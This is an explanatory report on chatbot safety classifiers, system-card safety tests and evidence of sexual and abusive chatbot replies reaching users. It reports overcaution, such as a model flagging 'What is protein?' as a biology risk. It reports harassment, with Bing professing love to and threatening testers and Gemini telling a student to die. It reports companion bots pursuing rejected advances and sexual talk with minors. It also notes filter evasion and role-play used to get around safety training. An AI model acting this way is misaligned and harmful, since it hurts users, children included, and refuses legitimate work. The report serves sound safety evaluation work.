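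## 2023 to 2026: classifiers built on large language models

A safety score learned from ratings, like LaMDA's, depends on the rules the raters applied. When a developer changes a rule, or users find a new way to draw harmful replies from a bot, the developer has to collect more ratings and retrain. In *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023) made the same criticism of the content classifiers of the time, which needed training examples of every unwanted behaviour.

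Newer classifiers avoid much of this work because the developer writes the rules in ordinary language, and a large language model applies them to a single message or a whole conversation. To prohibit something new, the developer adds a sentence to the rules. The 2021 classifiers had fixed categories and missed many sexual messages. It is hard to tell how much better the newer ones do on such messages, because published scores often combine many kinds of harm.

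### Examples in place of retraining

Meade and colleagues tried a related idea on the chatbot itself. When a user wrote something unsafe, their program searched 42,000 conversations for similar remarks that had received a constructive answer. It inserted up to ten of these conversations before the user's message as examples for the chatbot, whose weights did not change.

People compared replies that OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, wrote with and without ten examples from the ProsocialDialog collection. On unsafe remarks from the same collection, they judged the reply written with examples more prosocial in 71% of cases and the reply written without them more prosocial in 9%. The rest were ties. On DiaSafety, the figures were 57% and 14%. These are a better guide to how the method would handle unfamiliar remarks, because DiaSafety supplied none of the examples.

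Judges more often found the plain replies more engaging on ProsocialDialog (46% to 35%), but on DiaSafety they more often favored the replies with examples (54% to 27%).

### How gpt-oss-safeguard checks a message

Policy-reading classifiers use text in the same way, except that the text is a set of rules. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of such classifiers that anyone can download and run. The larger has about 120 billion parameters and the smaller about 20 billion. A check has four steps:

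1. The developer writes a policy that defines what counts as a violation.
2. The developer's program sends the model the policy and the text to check. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, this can be a user's message, a bot's reply or a whole chat.
3. The model writes out its reasoning and then a label. In the version that *gpt-oss-safeguard*, a page of Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes, the answer ends in either "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".
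4. The developer's program decides what to do with the label, for instance by blocking the reply or sending it to a person for review.

A policy can express distinctions that Replika's five labels could not. For example, it could permit romantic messages in general but forbid them once a user has asked the bot to stop, and a model that receives the whole chat could find that request. OpenAI did not test such a policy, so it is unknown how reliably the model would apply one. The developer would also have to supply the part of the chat that contains the request, which could be weeks old.

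The written reasoning makes errors easier to investigate, but OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material and depart from the policy the model is supposed to apply. A sensible explanation therefore does not prove that the label is right. *TRACE* (2026), a test for such classifiers, scores the label separately from the evidence the classifier gives for it.

### What OpenAI's tests measured

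OpenAI compared the two classifiers with the general-purpose models they were built from, with GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, and with Safety Reasoner, the classifier it uses internally. One test used messages that OpenAI had labelled and published in 2022. Another used ToxicChat, a public collection of messages people had sent to an open-source chatbot. In a third, each model had to apply several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if its labels were right for every policy.

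| Model | F1, OpenAI's 2022 set | F1, ToxicChat | All policies correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger | 82.9 | 79.3 | 46.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | 82.9 | 79.9 | 43.6 |
| Safety Reasoner | 82.8 | 81.3 | 52.2 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 79.8 | 81.0 | 43.2 |
| General model, larger | 80.4 | 76.7 | 32.5 |
| General model, smaller | 78.7 | 75.9 | 32.1 |

A general model already applied a written policy fairly well without special training for classification, and adding that training raised F1 by only two to four points. Model size mattered little, since the smaller classifier matched or beat the larger one on both public datasets.

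The last column is less alarming than it looks. If a test used ten policies and the model's errors on them were independent, a model with 92.6% accuracy on each policy would get all ten right 46.3% of the time. OpenAI does not give the number of policies. Still, a developer who wants one model to enforce a long rulebook in a single pass should expect it to get at least one rule wrong frequently.

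None of these scores is a recall figure, and a classifier with an F1 of 82.9 could have a recall of only 75%. OpenAI also gives no separate scores for sexual content or harassment. ToxicChat consists of user messages, which detectors have tended to classify more accurately than chatbot replies.

For languages other than English, OpenAI tested the models on a translated multiple-choice exam rather than on classification. The larger classifier scored 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI notes that the exam does not directly measure how well a model applies a policy. But a model that scores so much lower in Yoruba will probably also miss more veiled insults in that language.

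### Speed and the order of the checks

Reasoning about every message takes time and computing power, and OpenAI found that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the policy-reading model where the subject is nuanced, labelled examples are scarce and speed matters less than the quality of the label. Unwanted sexual messages are a nuanced subject, but a companion app has to filter them quickly because it must answer within seconds.

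To reduce computation and delay, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its Safety Reasoner examines. In some cases, it also runs the Safety Reasoner in the background while the conversation continues, so the user may already have read a harmful reply by the time the system intervenes.

The first arrangement saves money but lowers recall, because the second classifier sees only what the first has picked out and can't catch what the first misses. When either classifier can block a reply, adding the second can only increase the share of harm they catch. If each has a recall of 90%, the first arrangement catches 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of harmful messages, assuming that the second classifier does equally well on the messages it receives. It also produces far fewer false alarms. If the fast classifier picks out 5% of harmless messages and the slow one wrongly flags 2% of those,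 the system blocks only one harmless message in 1,000. The fast classifier should therefore err on the side of passing messages to the slow one.

### Scores, flags and thresholds

Companies also offer classification as an online service. The 2024 version of OpenAI's moderation service has a fixed list of categories, including sexual content, harassment and threatening harassment. For each category it returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag. The service does not block anything itself. The customer's program may act on the flag or instead compare the score with a threshold the customer chose.

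*Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for content classifiers, names Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail as examples of services that do not expose an explicit score or confidence value. An outside researcher can measure how such a service performs at the settings the company offers, but not at thresholds between them.

The choice of threshold matters most for harmless messages whose vocabulary resembles that of sexual harassment. Suppose a companion app's bot and its users write 100,000 messages. Of these, 1,000 are sexual harassment, 2,000 are harmless but sensitive, such as questions about contraception or a survivor's account of an assault, and 97,000 are ordinary. A hypothetical classifier might perform as follows.

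| Block if the score is at least | Harassment missed (of 1,000) | Sensitive messages blocked (of 2,000) | Ordinary messages blocked (of 97,000) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 40 | 10 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 300 | 97 | 68 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 900 | 970 | 34 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches 110 more harassing messages but blocks 1,473 more harmless ones, about 13 for each additional harassing message caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the app does when it blocks a message. Users may hardly notice if it only rewrites a reply, but abruptly changing the subject after a survivor's account may hurt someone who had finally decided to talk.

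The overall false positive rate, the share of all harmless messages that a classifier wrongly flags, hides this damage. At a threshold of 0.5, the rate is 0.4% overall but 15% for the sensitive messages. Developers should therefore measure the rate separately for sex education and survivors' accounts.

A developer using a classifier that reads a written policy can add an exception allowing medical questions and first-person accounts of abuse. If the model applies the exception correctly, it blocks fewer of these messages without missing more harassment. When a classifier gives only a score, the developer has to change the threshold to let more of these messages through, which also lets through more harassment.

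Developers can also greatly reduce false alarms on a subject after release. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 detects a possibly dangerous biology question, it hands the conversation to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered this switch. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced an update that cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. That figure alone doesn't show whether the new version misses dangerous questions more often. Switching models also wouldn't help much with harassment, since a weaker model can write an unwanted sexual message as easily as a strong one.

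### Hard test conversations

The scores above are for classifiers. Developers also report safety tests of new chatbots in documents called system cards, which show how often the chatbot itself breaks the developer's rules. OpenAI builds its main test from difficult conversations in which earlier models gave less than ideal replies. The model being tested continues each conversation, and a grader checks its reply against OpenAI's rules. OpenAI turns off the classifiers and other protections around the model, so the test measures only the effect of training.

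Such tests are far harder than a list of blunt requests. OpenAI ran both kinds of test on the smaller general model behind gpt-oss-safeguard. On the older, simpler test, the model broke the rules in 0.4% of its replies in a category that combined hate, extremism and threatening harassment. On the newer test, whose conversations have many turns, it broke them in 18.1% of its replies in the threatening harassment category. The categories don't match exactly, and the newer conversations are harder in ways besides length, but a developer who tested only single requests would have concluded that the problem was almost solved.

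Scores on the hard conversations have improved. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that between the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5, the share of replies that broke the rules fell from 21.5% to 9.0% for exploitative sexual content and from 34.7% to 29.4% for threatening harassment. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reported that the three GPT-5.6 models broke the rules on sexual content in 3.4% to 5.6% of replies and the rules on hate, which now included harassment, in at most 1.8%. OpenAI changes its tests and graders over time, so the 2025 and 2026 figures give only a rough idea of the trend.

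Progress between versions was not steady. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the versions released to ChatGPT users that August, compares several models on the same tests. The table gives the percentage of replies that broke the rules.

| Model | Sexual content | Sexual content, stricter rules for under-18s | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 11.2 | – | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 16.4 | 11.2 | 0 |
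| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 1.1 | 4.2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 8.6 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 2.6 | 1.6 | 3.5 |

The failure rate for sexual content nearly tripled between the June update and GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI found the difference statistically significant. GPT-5.6 Sol did no worse than the June update on the separate test for teenagers. OpenAI trains its models not to take part in romantic role-play with users it believes are under 18, so this protection depends on recognising who is under 18. The result suggests that a model can keep to stricter rules for one group while its behaviour towards others gets worse.

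OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across OpenAI's safety tests and was also less likely to refuse harmless requests. It improved on all six tests for under-18s, including sexual content. Deliberate attempts to evade a model's training can still succeed, although Astra resisted them significantly better than Sol did.

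Anthropic similarly reports that Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly to a high proportion of single harmful requests and had one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests among recent models. Single requests are the easier test, as OpenAI's two sets of conversations showed.

### Forecasting what ordinary users will get

Hard conversations are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how often ordinary users get a harmful reply. To estimate this for GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI simulated its use:

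1. Take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5.
2. Remove the last reply and have GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one.
3. Have an automatic grader label the new replies.
4. Do the same with GPT-5.5 and compare the two rates.

GPT-5.6 Sol was forecast to produce sexual content that broke OpenAI's rules in 0.07% of its replies, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5. The forecast for harassment was about 8.6 replies in 100,000. On the hard conversations, the same model had failed on sexual content 5.2% of the time, about 75 times the forecast rate.

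A rate of 0.07% is about one reply in 1,400, far below the 1.1% of BlenderBot 3's replies that crowd workers called inappropriate in 2022. The rate was lower even though BlenderBot 3's filters were running and the simulation left out OpenAI's filters. However, the definitions differ, and so do the users, since many people went to BlenderBot 3 to provoke it.

The simulation performed well when OpenAI used it to reproduce rates it already knew for GPT-5.5, with a typical error of a factor of 1.2. Its estimates for the rarest categories were less certain, particularly because the grader could make mistakes. If the grader wrongly flagged just 0.02% of safe replies, that would add 20 false cases per 100,000, more than twice the whole forecast for harassment. Harmful replies that the grader missed would lower the estimate.

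OpenAI left out conversations with images or other media, and conversations from users who had opted out of letting the company train on their data. People who discuss sex or abuse may be more likely to opt out. The method also replaces only the last reply in a conversation. GPT-5.5 wrote the earlier replies, so the simulation cannot show whether a new model would gradually lead a conversation towards sex over 20 turns.

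The figures also count violations of OpenAI's rules rather than unwelcome replies. A forbidden explicit story counts toward the 0.07% even if the user asked for it, but a mildly flirtatious remark the user didn't want may not, though such remarks matter more for a companion app.

### Adding a classifier to a model with safety training

After finding that GPT-5.6 Sol had got worse at handling sexual content, OpenAI added a protection outside the model, intended to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users. The 8.6% failure rate was measured without this protection, so it doesn't show what users received. It would be most useful to test the model and the protection together.

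To bring the rate back to the 3.0% of the previous model, the block would have to catch about 65% of the replies that broke the rules:

8.6% × (1 − 0.65) ≈ 3.0%

OpenAI aimed the block at graphic material, so it might do better than that if most of the failures were graphic, but would do worse if many were milder. Running it on the same test conversations would show which is the case.

The nearest direct evidence comes from another field, biosecurity. In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio (2026) tested versions of an OpenAI model with different safeguards switched on. One task consisted of dangerous biology requests that the model should refuse. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused when the outside classifiers were off, while every version with the full set of safeguards refused every request. SecureBio reported the weakness to OpenAI, which then supplied a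 version that refused every request even with the classifiers off.

In this test, the outer safeguards made up for the almost complete failure of the model's training. The result shows the value of testing each layer separately, because a test of the finished product would have missed that failure. But the result probably overstates how well a classifier could suppress sexual harassment. OpenAI has put special effort into biology. A classifier can also judge requests for dangerous biological help mostly by their content, because they are forbidden for nearly everyone, but it cannot judge sexual harassment that way.

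*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes Anthropic's two models as the same model, with classifiers added to Fable. Researchers could similarly give both the same conversations about sex and harassment and have people judge the replies, to measure how much harm the classifiers removed and how much harmless talk they interrupted.

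## 2023 to 2026: sexual and abusive replies that still reached users

OpenAI could forecast failure rates because it has its users' conversations. Outsiders must rely on what users publish, tests with simulated or disguised users, and incidents that reach the press or the courts. Eleven studies and tests from 2024 to 2026 are relevant to how often deployed chatbots still send harmful replies. Six analyse conversations or posts that users put online, which show that sexual and abusive replies occur but not how often. The other five are controlled tests, which give rates only for the kinds of conversation the testers chose. None of the eleven was designed to measure unprompted advances or insults in ordinary chat.

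### Conversations that users shared

*My Replika Cheated on Me and She Liked It* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an early version of *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, draws on 35,390 screenshots of conversations with Replika. About 10,000 people posted them on Reddit's main Replika forum between March 2017 and March 2023, so nearly all the screenshots predate the removal of erotic role-play. Two researchers labelled 2,000 screenshots by hand, and GPT-4o labelled the rest.

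They classed 29% of the screenshots as harmful and sorted these into six categories. The last column shows each category recalculated as a share of all screenshots.

| Category | Share of harmful screenshots (%) | Share of all screenshots (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3 | 10.0 |
| Relational transgression, such as manipulation or "infidelity" | 25.9 | 7.6 |
| False information | 18.7 | 5.5 |
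| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4 | 2.7 |
| Encouraging self-harm or substance abuse | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| Privacy violations | 4.1 | 1.2 |

The first category includes 1,678 cases of sexual misconduct, or 4.7% of all screenshots. The label mainly covers advances that the user had visibly rejected. In one example, a user shouted "STOP" during a forced kiss, and the bot asked whether it should stop. The label also covers sexual talk involving minors and replies that made light of unethical sexual practices.

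Zhang and colleagues also classify a bot's role in a harm as perpetrator, instigator, facilitator or enabler, depending on who started the harmful behaviour and how actively the bot took part. This resembles the distinction between unprompted and provoked harm, and it matters here because some users were testing the bot. In one popular challenge, users gave their Replika an imaginary knife or gun to see what it would do.

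People post what surprises or upsets them, so the 29% is not Replika's residual rate. If users were ten times as likely to share a harmful conversation as a harmless one, a true share of 4% would appear as 29% among shared conversations. Sexual harassment could instead be underrepresented, since some people would be too embarrassed to post it.

For *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) gathered 43,851 snippets from the same forum, dating from January 2021 to January 2026. Several language models flagged suspicious snippets, and a human annotator labelled 2,123 of these with help from further models. About 48% of the labelled snippets were classed as sexual behaviour. That is three times the share of sexual misconduct among Zhang and colleagues' harmful screenshots, but the definition is broader. Ren and colleagues also count sexual talk that the user began and the bot continued,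 much of which may have been welcome.

### What people complain about on forums

Posts in users' own words can show what bothered them, which a screenshot often can't. Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi (2026), in *Technically Love*, narrowed 1.38 million Reddit posts to 3,292 whose writers clearly described their own romantic or sexual relationship with an AI. They grouped 665 of these (20.2%) under "risky and undesired bot behaviour".

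Only some of the 665 posts in that group concern unwanted sex. Many reported unsolicited or exaggerated advances, and one asked why the writer's character had suddenly become "rapey". Many others complained that the bot talked nonsense, changed gender or forgot a wedding date. Some complained that it had lost interest in sex, or worried that it had a will of its own. Chang and colleagues don't count advances separately, so posts about them make up at most 20.2% of this sample. The sample also leaves out people who only ever wanted a friend, who were among the angriest reviewers in the Drexel study of Replika.

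Sex was rarely the main topic in another set of posts. Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, had three language models code 5,504 posts from AI companion forums. Of the 970 posts mainly about the writer's relationship with their own bot, 73 (7.5%) had sex as their main topic. By the study's percentages, about 17 of the 73 expressed purely negative feelings. Fabes warns against reading too much into these figures. Some forums ban explicit material, people may censor themselves, and each post received only one topic, so a post about companionship that also mentioned an unwanted advance would not be counted under sex. The search terms, which included "soulmate" and "I love", also favoured posts by people attached to their bots.

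In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) read 2,078 Reddit posts about Character.AI, where users create characters for others to talk to. A small group of users objected that characters steered ordinary stories towards sex, sometimes even when the roleplay was between a parent and child. One posted a screenshot of coercive sexual behaviour with a warning for other survivors. Far more users resented the filters on sexual content, which could cut off a reply halfway through, and some exchanged tips for evading them.

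A developer who went by the number of complaints would therefore loosen the filters. But users who receive an unwanted description of assault have a more serious complaint than users who lose a scene they wanted. People who leave an app after such a message may also stop posting about it.

### Simulated users

For *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) sent messages to Replika and Character.AI themselves rather than relying on what users chose to post.

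1. They wrote descriptions of nine invented users with a language model's help, and a clinical psychologist chose the most suitable versions. Eight had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder. The ninth belonged to the misogynistic "incel" community.
2. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, played each user, and a checking program sent back messages that were out of character.
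3. Each user first got to know the bot in about 40 neutral exchanges.
4. The user then took the bot through nine risky scenarios, five of them common to all users. There were 25 different scenarios in total.
5. GPT-5 judged whether each reply was harmful, given the message before it. A reply was harmful if it encouraged or normalised something dangerous, reinforced a harmful belief or otherwise undermined safety.

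By this measure, 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies and 35.7% of Character.AI's 1,586 were harmful. On Character.AI, the researchers used two neutral romantic characters and avoided ones with names like "Toxic Girlfriend", which would have inflated the rate.

These rates are rough. The researchers labelled 250 of the Replika exchanges themselves, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs 86.8% of the time. GPT-5 therefore mislabelled nearly as many replies as it labelled harmful. With that accuracy, Replika's true rate could be anywhere from about 2%, if all the errors were false alarms, to about 28%, if they were all misses, though neither extreme is likely.

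Most of the harm was neither sexual nor abusive. Replika used a warm and caring tone to support plans to skip meals or drink every night. More than 90% of its replies affirmed or echoed the user, and only 23 refused or set a limit. The five shared scenarios, two of them sexual, gave very different results for Replika.

| Scenario | Harmful replies (%) |
|---|---|
| The user brings a knife into sexual role-play | 48.6 |
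| The user has feelings for the bot despite having a partner | 12.5 |
| The user shares financial details | 7.6 |
| The user starts explicit role-play, then says "stop" | 2.1 |
| The user has read a friend's private messages | 0.7 |

Replika continued a scene with a knife, but this is provoked harm because the user introduced the knife. The "stop" scenario is more relevant to user correction, though it is unclear how many of the nine conversations tested a user's refusal. In the one example the paper prints from this scenario, the simulated user is the aggressor and Replika is the one asking to stop. The 2.1% figure therefore may not mean that Replika, unlike the bot in the app reviews, now nearly always stops when a user asks.

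The neutral opening chats allow a rough estimate of unprompted harm. The paper's figures by type of user imply about 237 harmful replies in total, about 233 of them in the scenarios. That leaves about four in roughly 380 opening exchanges, or 1%. The headline rate of 15.2% implies about 254 harmful replies in total, which would raise the estimate to nearly 6%. The paper doesn't describe what was wrong with the replies in the opening chats. All the Replika accounts were paid and set to "boyfriend" or "girlfriend", so the test couldn't show whether the bot makes advances to users who choose a friend instead.

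Another test covered far more platforms but used only isolated questions. Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, put 5,000 questions to 100 popular characters and 100 others on each of 16 platforms, with each character answering 50. An automatic judge scored every answer from 1 to 5, and scores of 3 or more counted as unsafe. The average rate of unsafe answers was 65.1%, compared with 17.7% for a group of general-purpose models.

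The 65.1% is a poor measure of unwanted advances. The questions came from the hardest part of an existing test and covered 16 subjects, including fraud, illegal activity, toxic content and adult content. Wei and colleagues didn't count sexual answers as unsafe when a character was meant to give them. They also asked each question twice in a row and judged the two answers together, which gave a character two chances to fail.

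The gap between the platforms and the general-purpose models is harder to dismiss. Wei and colleagues suggest that many platforms retrain existing models to stay in character and speak more freely, which can weaken the models' original safety training. Role-play is also a well-known way to get around safety training. Safety also varied between characters on the same platform. A model trained on features such as a character's personality and relationship to the user identified the less safe characters with an F1 of 81. A platform could use such a model to warn users before a conversation starts.

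### Children and accounts posing as children

Sexual replies to children count as harmful whether or not the child welcomed them, and there is strong evidence that they occur. Some of the Replika complaints that Namvarpour and colleagues collected came from users who said they were minors. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, includes an account from a user who told a bot during role-play that they were underage. The bot continued with sexual language and unwanted physical contact between the characters.

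In September 2025 two American advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, reported on 50 hours of conversation between Character.AI characters and adult testers using children's accounts. They logged 669 harmful interactions, roughly one every four and a half minutes, and classed 296 of them as grooming or sexual exploitation. A child's account therefore did not reliably prevent sexual talk. But the rate depends on which characters the testers chose and how they steered the conversation, and a child who only wanted help with a story might have seen much less.

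The broadest test of this kind covered violence, not sexual or abusive replies. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* describes an investigation that the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN published in March 2026. They opened accounts with a stated age of 13 on ten platforms, including Replika and Character.AI, and asked for help planning attacks. Eight of the ten chatbots helped, which is further evidence that stating a young age doesn't make a chatbot safe.

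### Bing in 2023 and Gemini in 2024

General-purpose assistants have also abused users, and in two well-known cases the company offered an explanation. In February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited number of testers access to a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot said it loved him and insisted that he was unhappily married. Roose had partly provoked this by earlier asking it to describe its "shadow self", but it kept saying it loved him after he changed the subject. Other testers published replies in which it insulted or threatened them.

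Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model and that it sometimes copied the tone of the questions. On 17 February the company limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, and it began to relax the limits within days. Unlike classifiers, ratings or user reports, a length limit requires no judgement about any particular message, but it prevents harmless long conversations as well as harmful ones. A companion app could hardly adopt such a limit, because it sells long conversations.

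In November 2024 a graduate student in Michigan was using Google's Gemini for homework about the problems older people face. After a series of ordinary questions, Gemini told the student that they were a burden on society and should die. Nothing in the published conversation explains the message. Google told CBS News that language models sometimes produce nonsensical responses, that the message had broken its rules, and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. It didn't say what had caused the message or why its filters hadn't blocked it.

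"Nonsensical" is an odd description of a fluent and clearly hostile message. A classifier that checked finished replies for threats and insults should have caught it easily, since it needed little context. The case shows that an assistant with several safeguards can still abuse a user unprovoked. Nobody outside Google knows how many conversations went by without such a message, so the case can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

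### Rules that allowed the replies

Some harmful replies reach users because a company has decided to allow them. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set out which chatbot replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. It allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, but not describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It also allowed some statements that demeaned people because of their race.

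Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but said the examples involving children were mistaken and conflicted with its policies. It said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Later that month, it said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. The document shows what Meta's written standards allowed, but not how many children received such messages.

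If crowd workers follow written standards of this kind, the classifiers and reward models trained on their ratings will allow the same replies. Users' reports would then be the only one of the three safeguards likely to reveal the problem, and a child may not report it.

On Character.AI, the descriptions users write for their characters go into the model. Kieserman and colleagues found popular descriptions in which the character hits, kidnaps or tortures the user, so an abusive character may be behaving as its creator intended. The platform checks descriptions for forbidden words, but the researchers found a character described as a "pedophile", which was still there several months after they reported it. Futurism found characters modelled on school shooters with simple keyword searches, and noted that the platform's text filters had not prevented people from creating them.

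### Keeping children out

Character.AI first tried to protect teenagers with filters. In December 2024 it introduced a separate model for them, with stricter limits on romantic and suggestive replies. In late October 2025 it announced that from 25 November it would stop letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. Until then, it capped their chats at two hours a day and gradually lowered the cap. It also said it would add new ways to check users' ages.

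A filter that misses 10% of sexual replies can still let some through to every child who would have received them. An age check that misses 10% of children keeps the other 90% from getting any replies at all, so it protects more children completely. The children it misses get the adult version of the service and depend on whatever filters that version has.

It also removes harmless conversations. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, some users supported stronger protection for minors but objected to sudden, total bans. One pointed out that many teenagers use the apps mainly for comfort and creativity. Some also worried about privacy, understandably, since an age check may involve a photograph or an identity document.

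California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, is narrower. It requires operators to take reasonable steps to stop a bot from sending sexually explicit images to a user they know is a minor, or from telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. The law doesn't appear to cover less explicit flirtation, or any child whose age the operator doesn't know.

### Lawsuits and inquiries

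Parents have brought several cases against Character.AI. In October 2024, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, alleged in the first case that the company's chatbots had drawn her son into sexual conversations and were responsible for his suicide. Two months later, a Texas family alleged that the app had exposed their young daughter to sexualised content. Kentucky's attorney general also sued in January 2026, alleging among other things that the company had exposed minors to sexual conduct. These are allegations, but the complaints reproduce conversations that a court could check.

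In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the Florida case to proceed. According to Futurism, the parties are settling it, while other cases continue. If they settle, no court would decide whether the bot's replies caused the death or whether the company's safeguards were adequate. The company's internal records, which might contain the missing rates, would also stay largely out of public view.

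The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in September 2025, ordering seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI but not Luka, to explain how they test and monitor their companion chatbots for harm to children. The orders are requests for information and don't imply that a company has broken the law. If the Commission publishes what it learns, it could show how often harmful replies still reach users in ordinary use, which forums and outside tests can't establish.

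### Whether newer models do this less

The two collections of Replika screenshots show no trend in either direction. Zhang and colleagues classed 29% of theirs as harmful, while the first round of screening by Ren and colleagues, whose material runs to 2026, picked out 20%. But Ren and colleagues used only eight of the earlier study's 13 types of harm, leaving out false information, for example. Those eight types account for 17% of the older screenshots, so the lower overall figure is not evidence of improvement. The periods also overlap by two years, and different language models sorted the screenshots.

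The evidence is better for general-purpose assistants. No published test has repeated the Bing or Gemini conversations with their successors on a large scale. But if current assistants often harassed users without provocation, OpenAI's forecast from a random sample of conversations should have been higher than nine harassing replies in 100,000.

Recent models can still give harmful replies, though. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested companion apps and new general-purpose models in conversations with users in crisis. The researchers counted the harmful features in each conversation and called the harm intense if there were at least five.

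| System | Conversations with intense harm (%) |
|---|---|
| Companion apps | 58 to 95 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0 |

Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, did about as badly as the companion apps, although it recognised the crisis 85% of the time. Even the two safest models produced at least one harmful feature in nearly half of the conversations. The conversations were about crises, so these percentages don't apply to sexual or insulting replies. But the results suggest that how a company trains and configures its model matters at least as much as how new the model is.

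It is unknown whether unprompted advances by companion apps have become rarer since 2023. In a fairly cheap test, simulated users could set the companion to "friend", chat about work and hobbies, and repeat the same conversations after each update. The testers would need about 4,700 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of advances from 1% to 0.5% of replies. That is nearly three times as many as Juneja and Lomidze collected from Replika.
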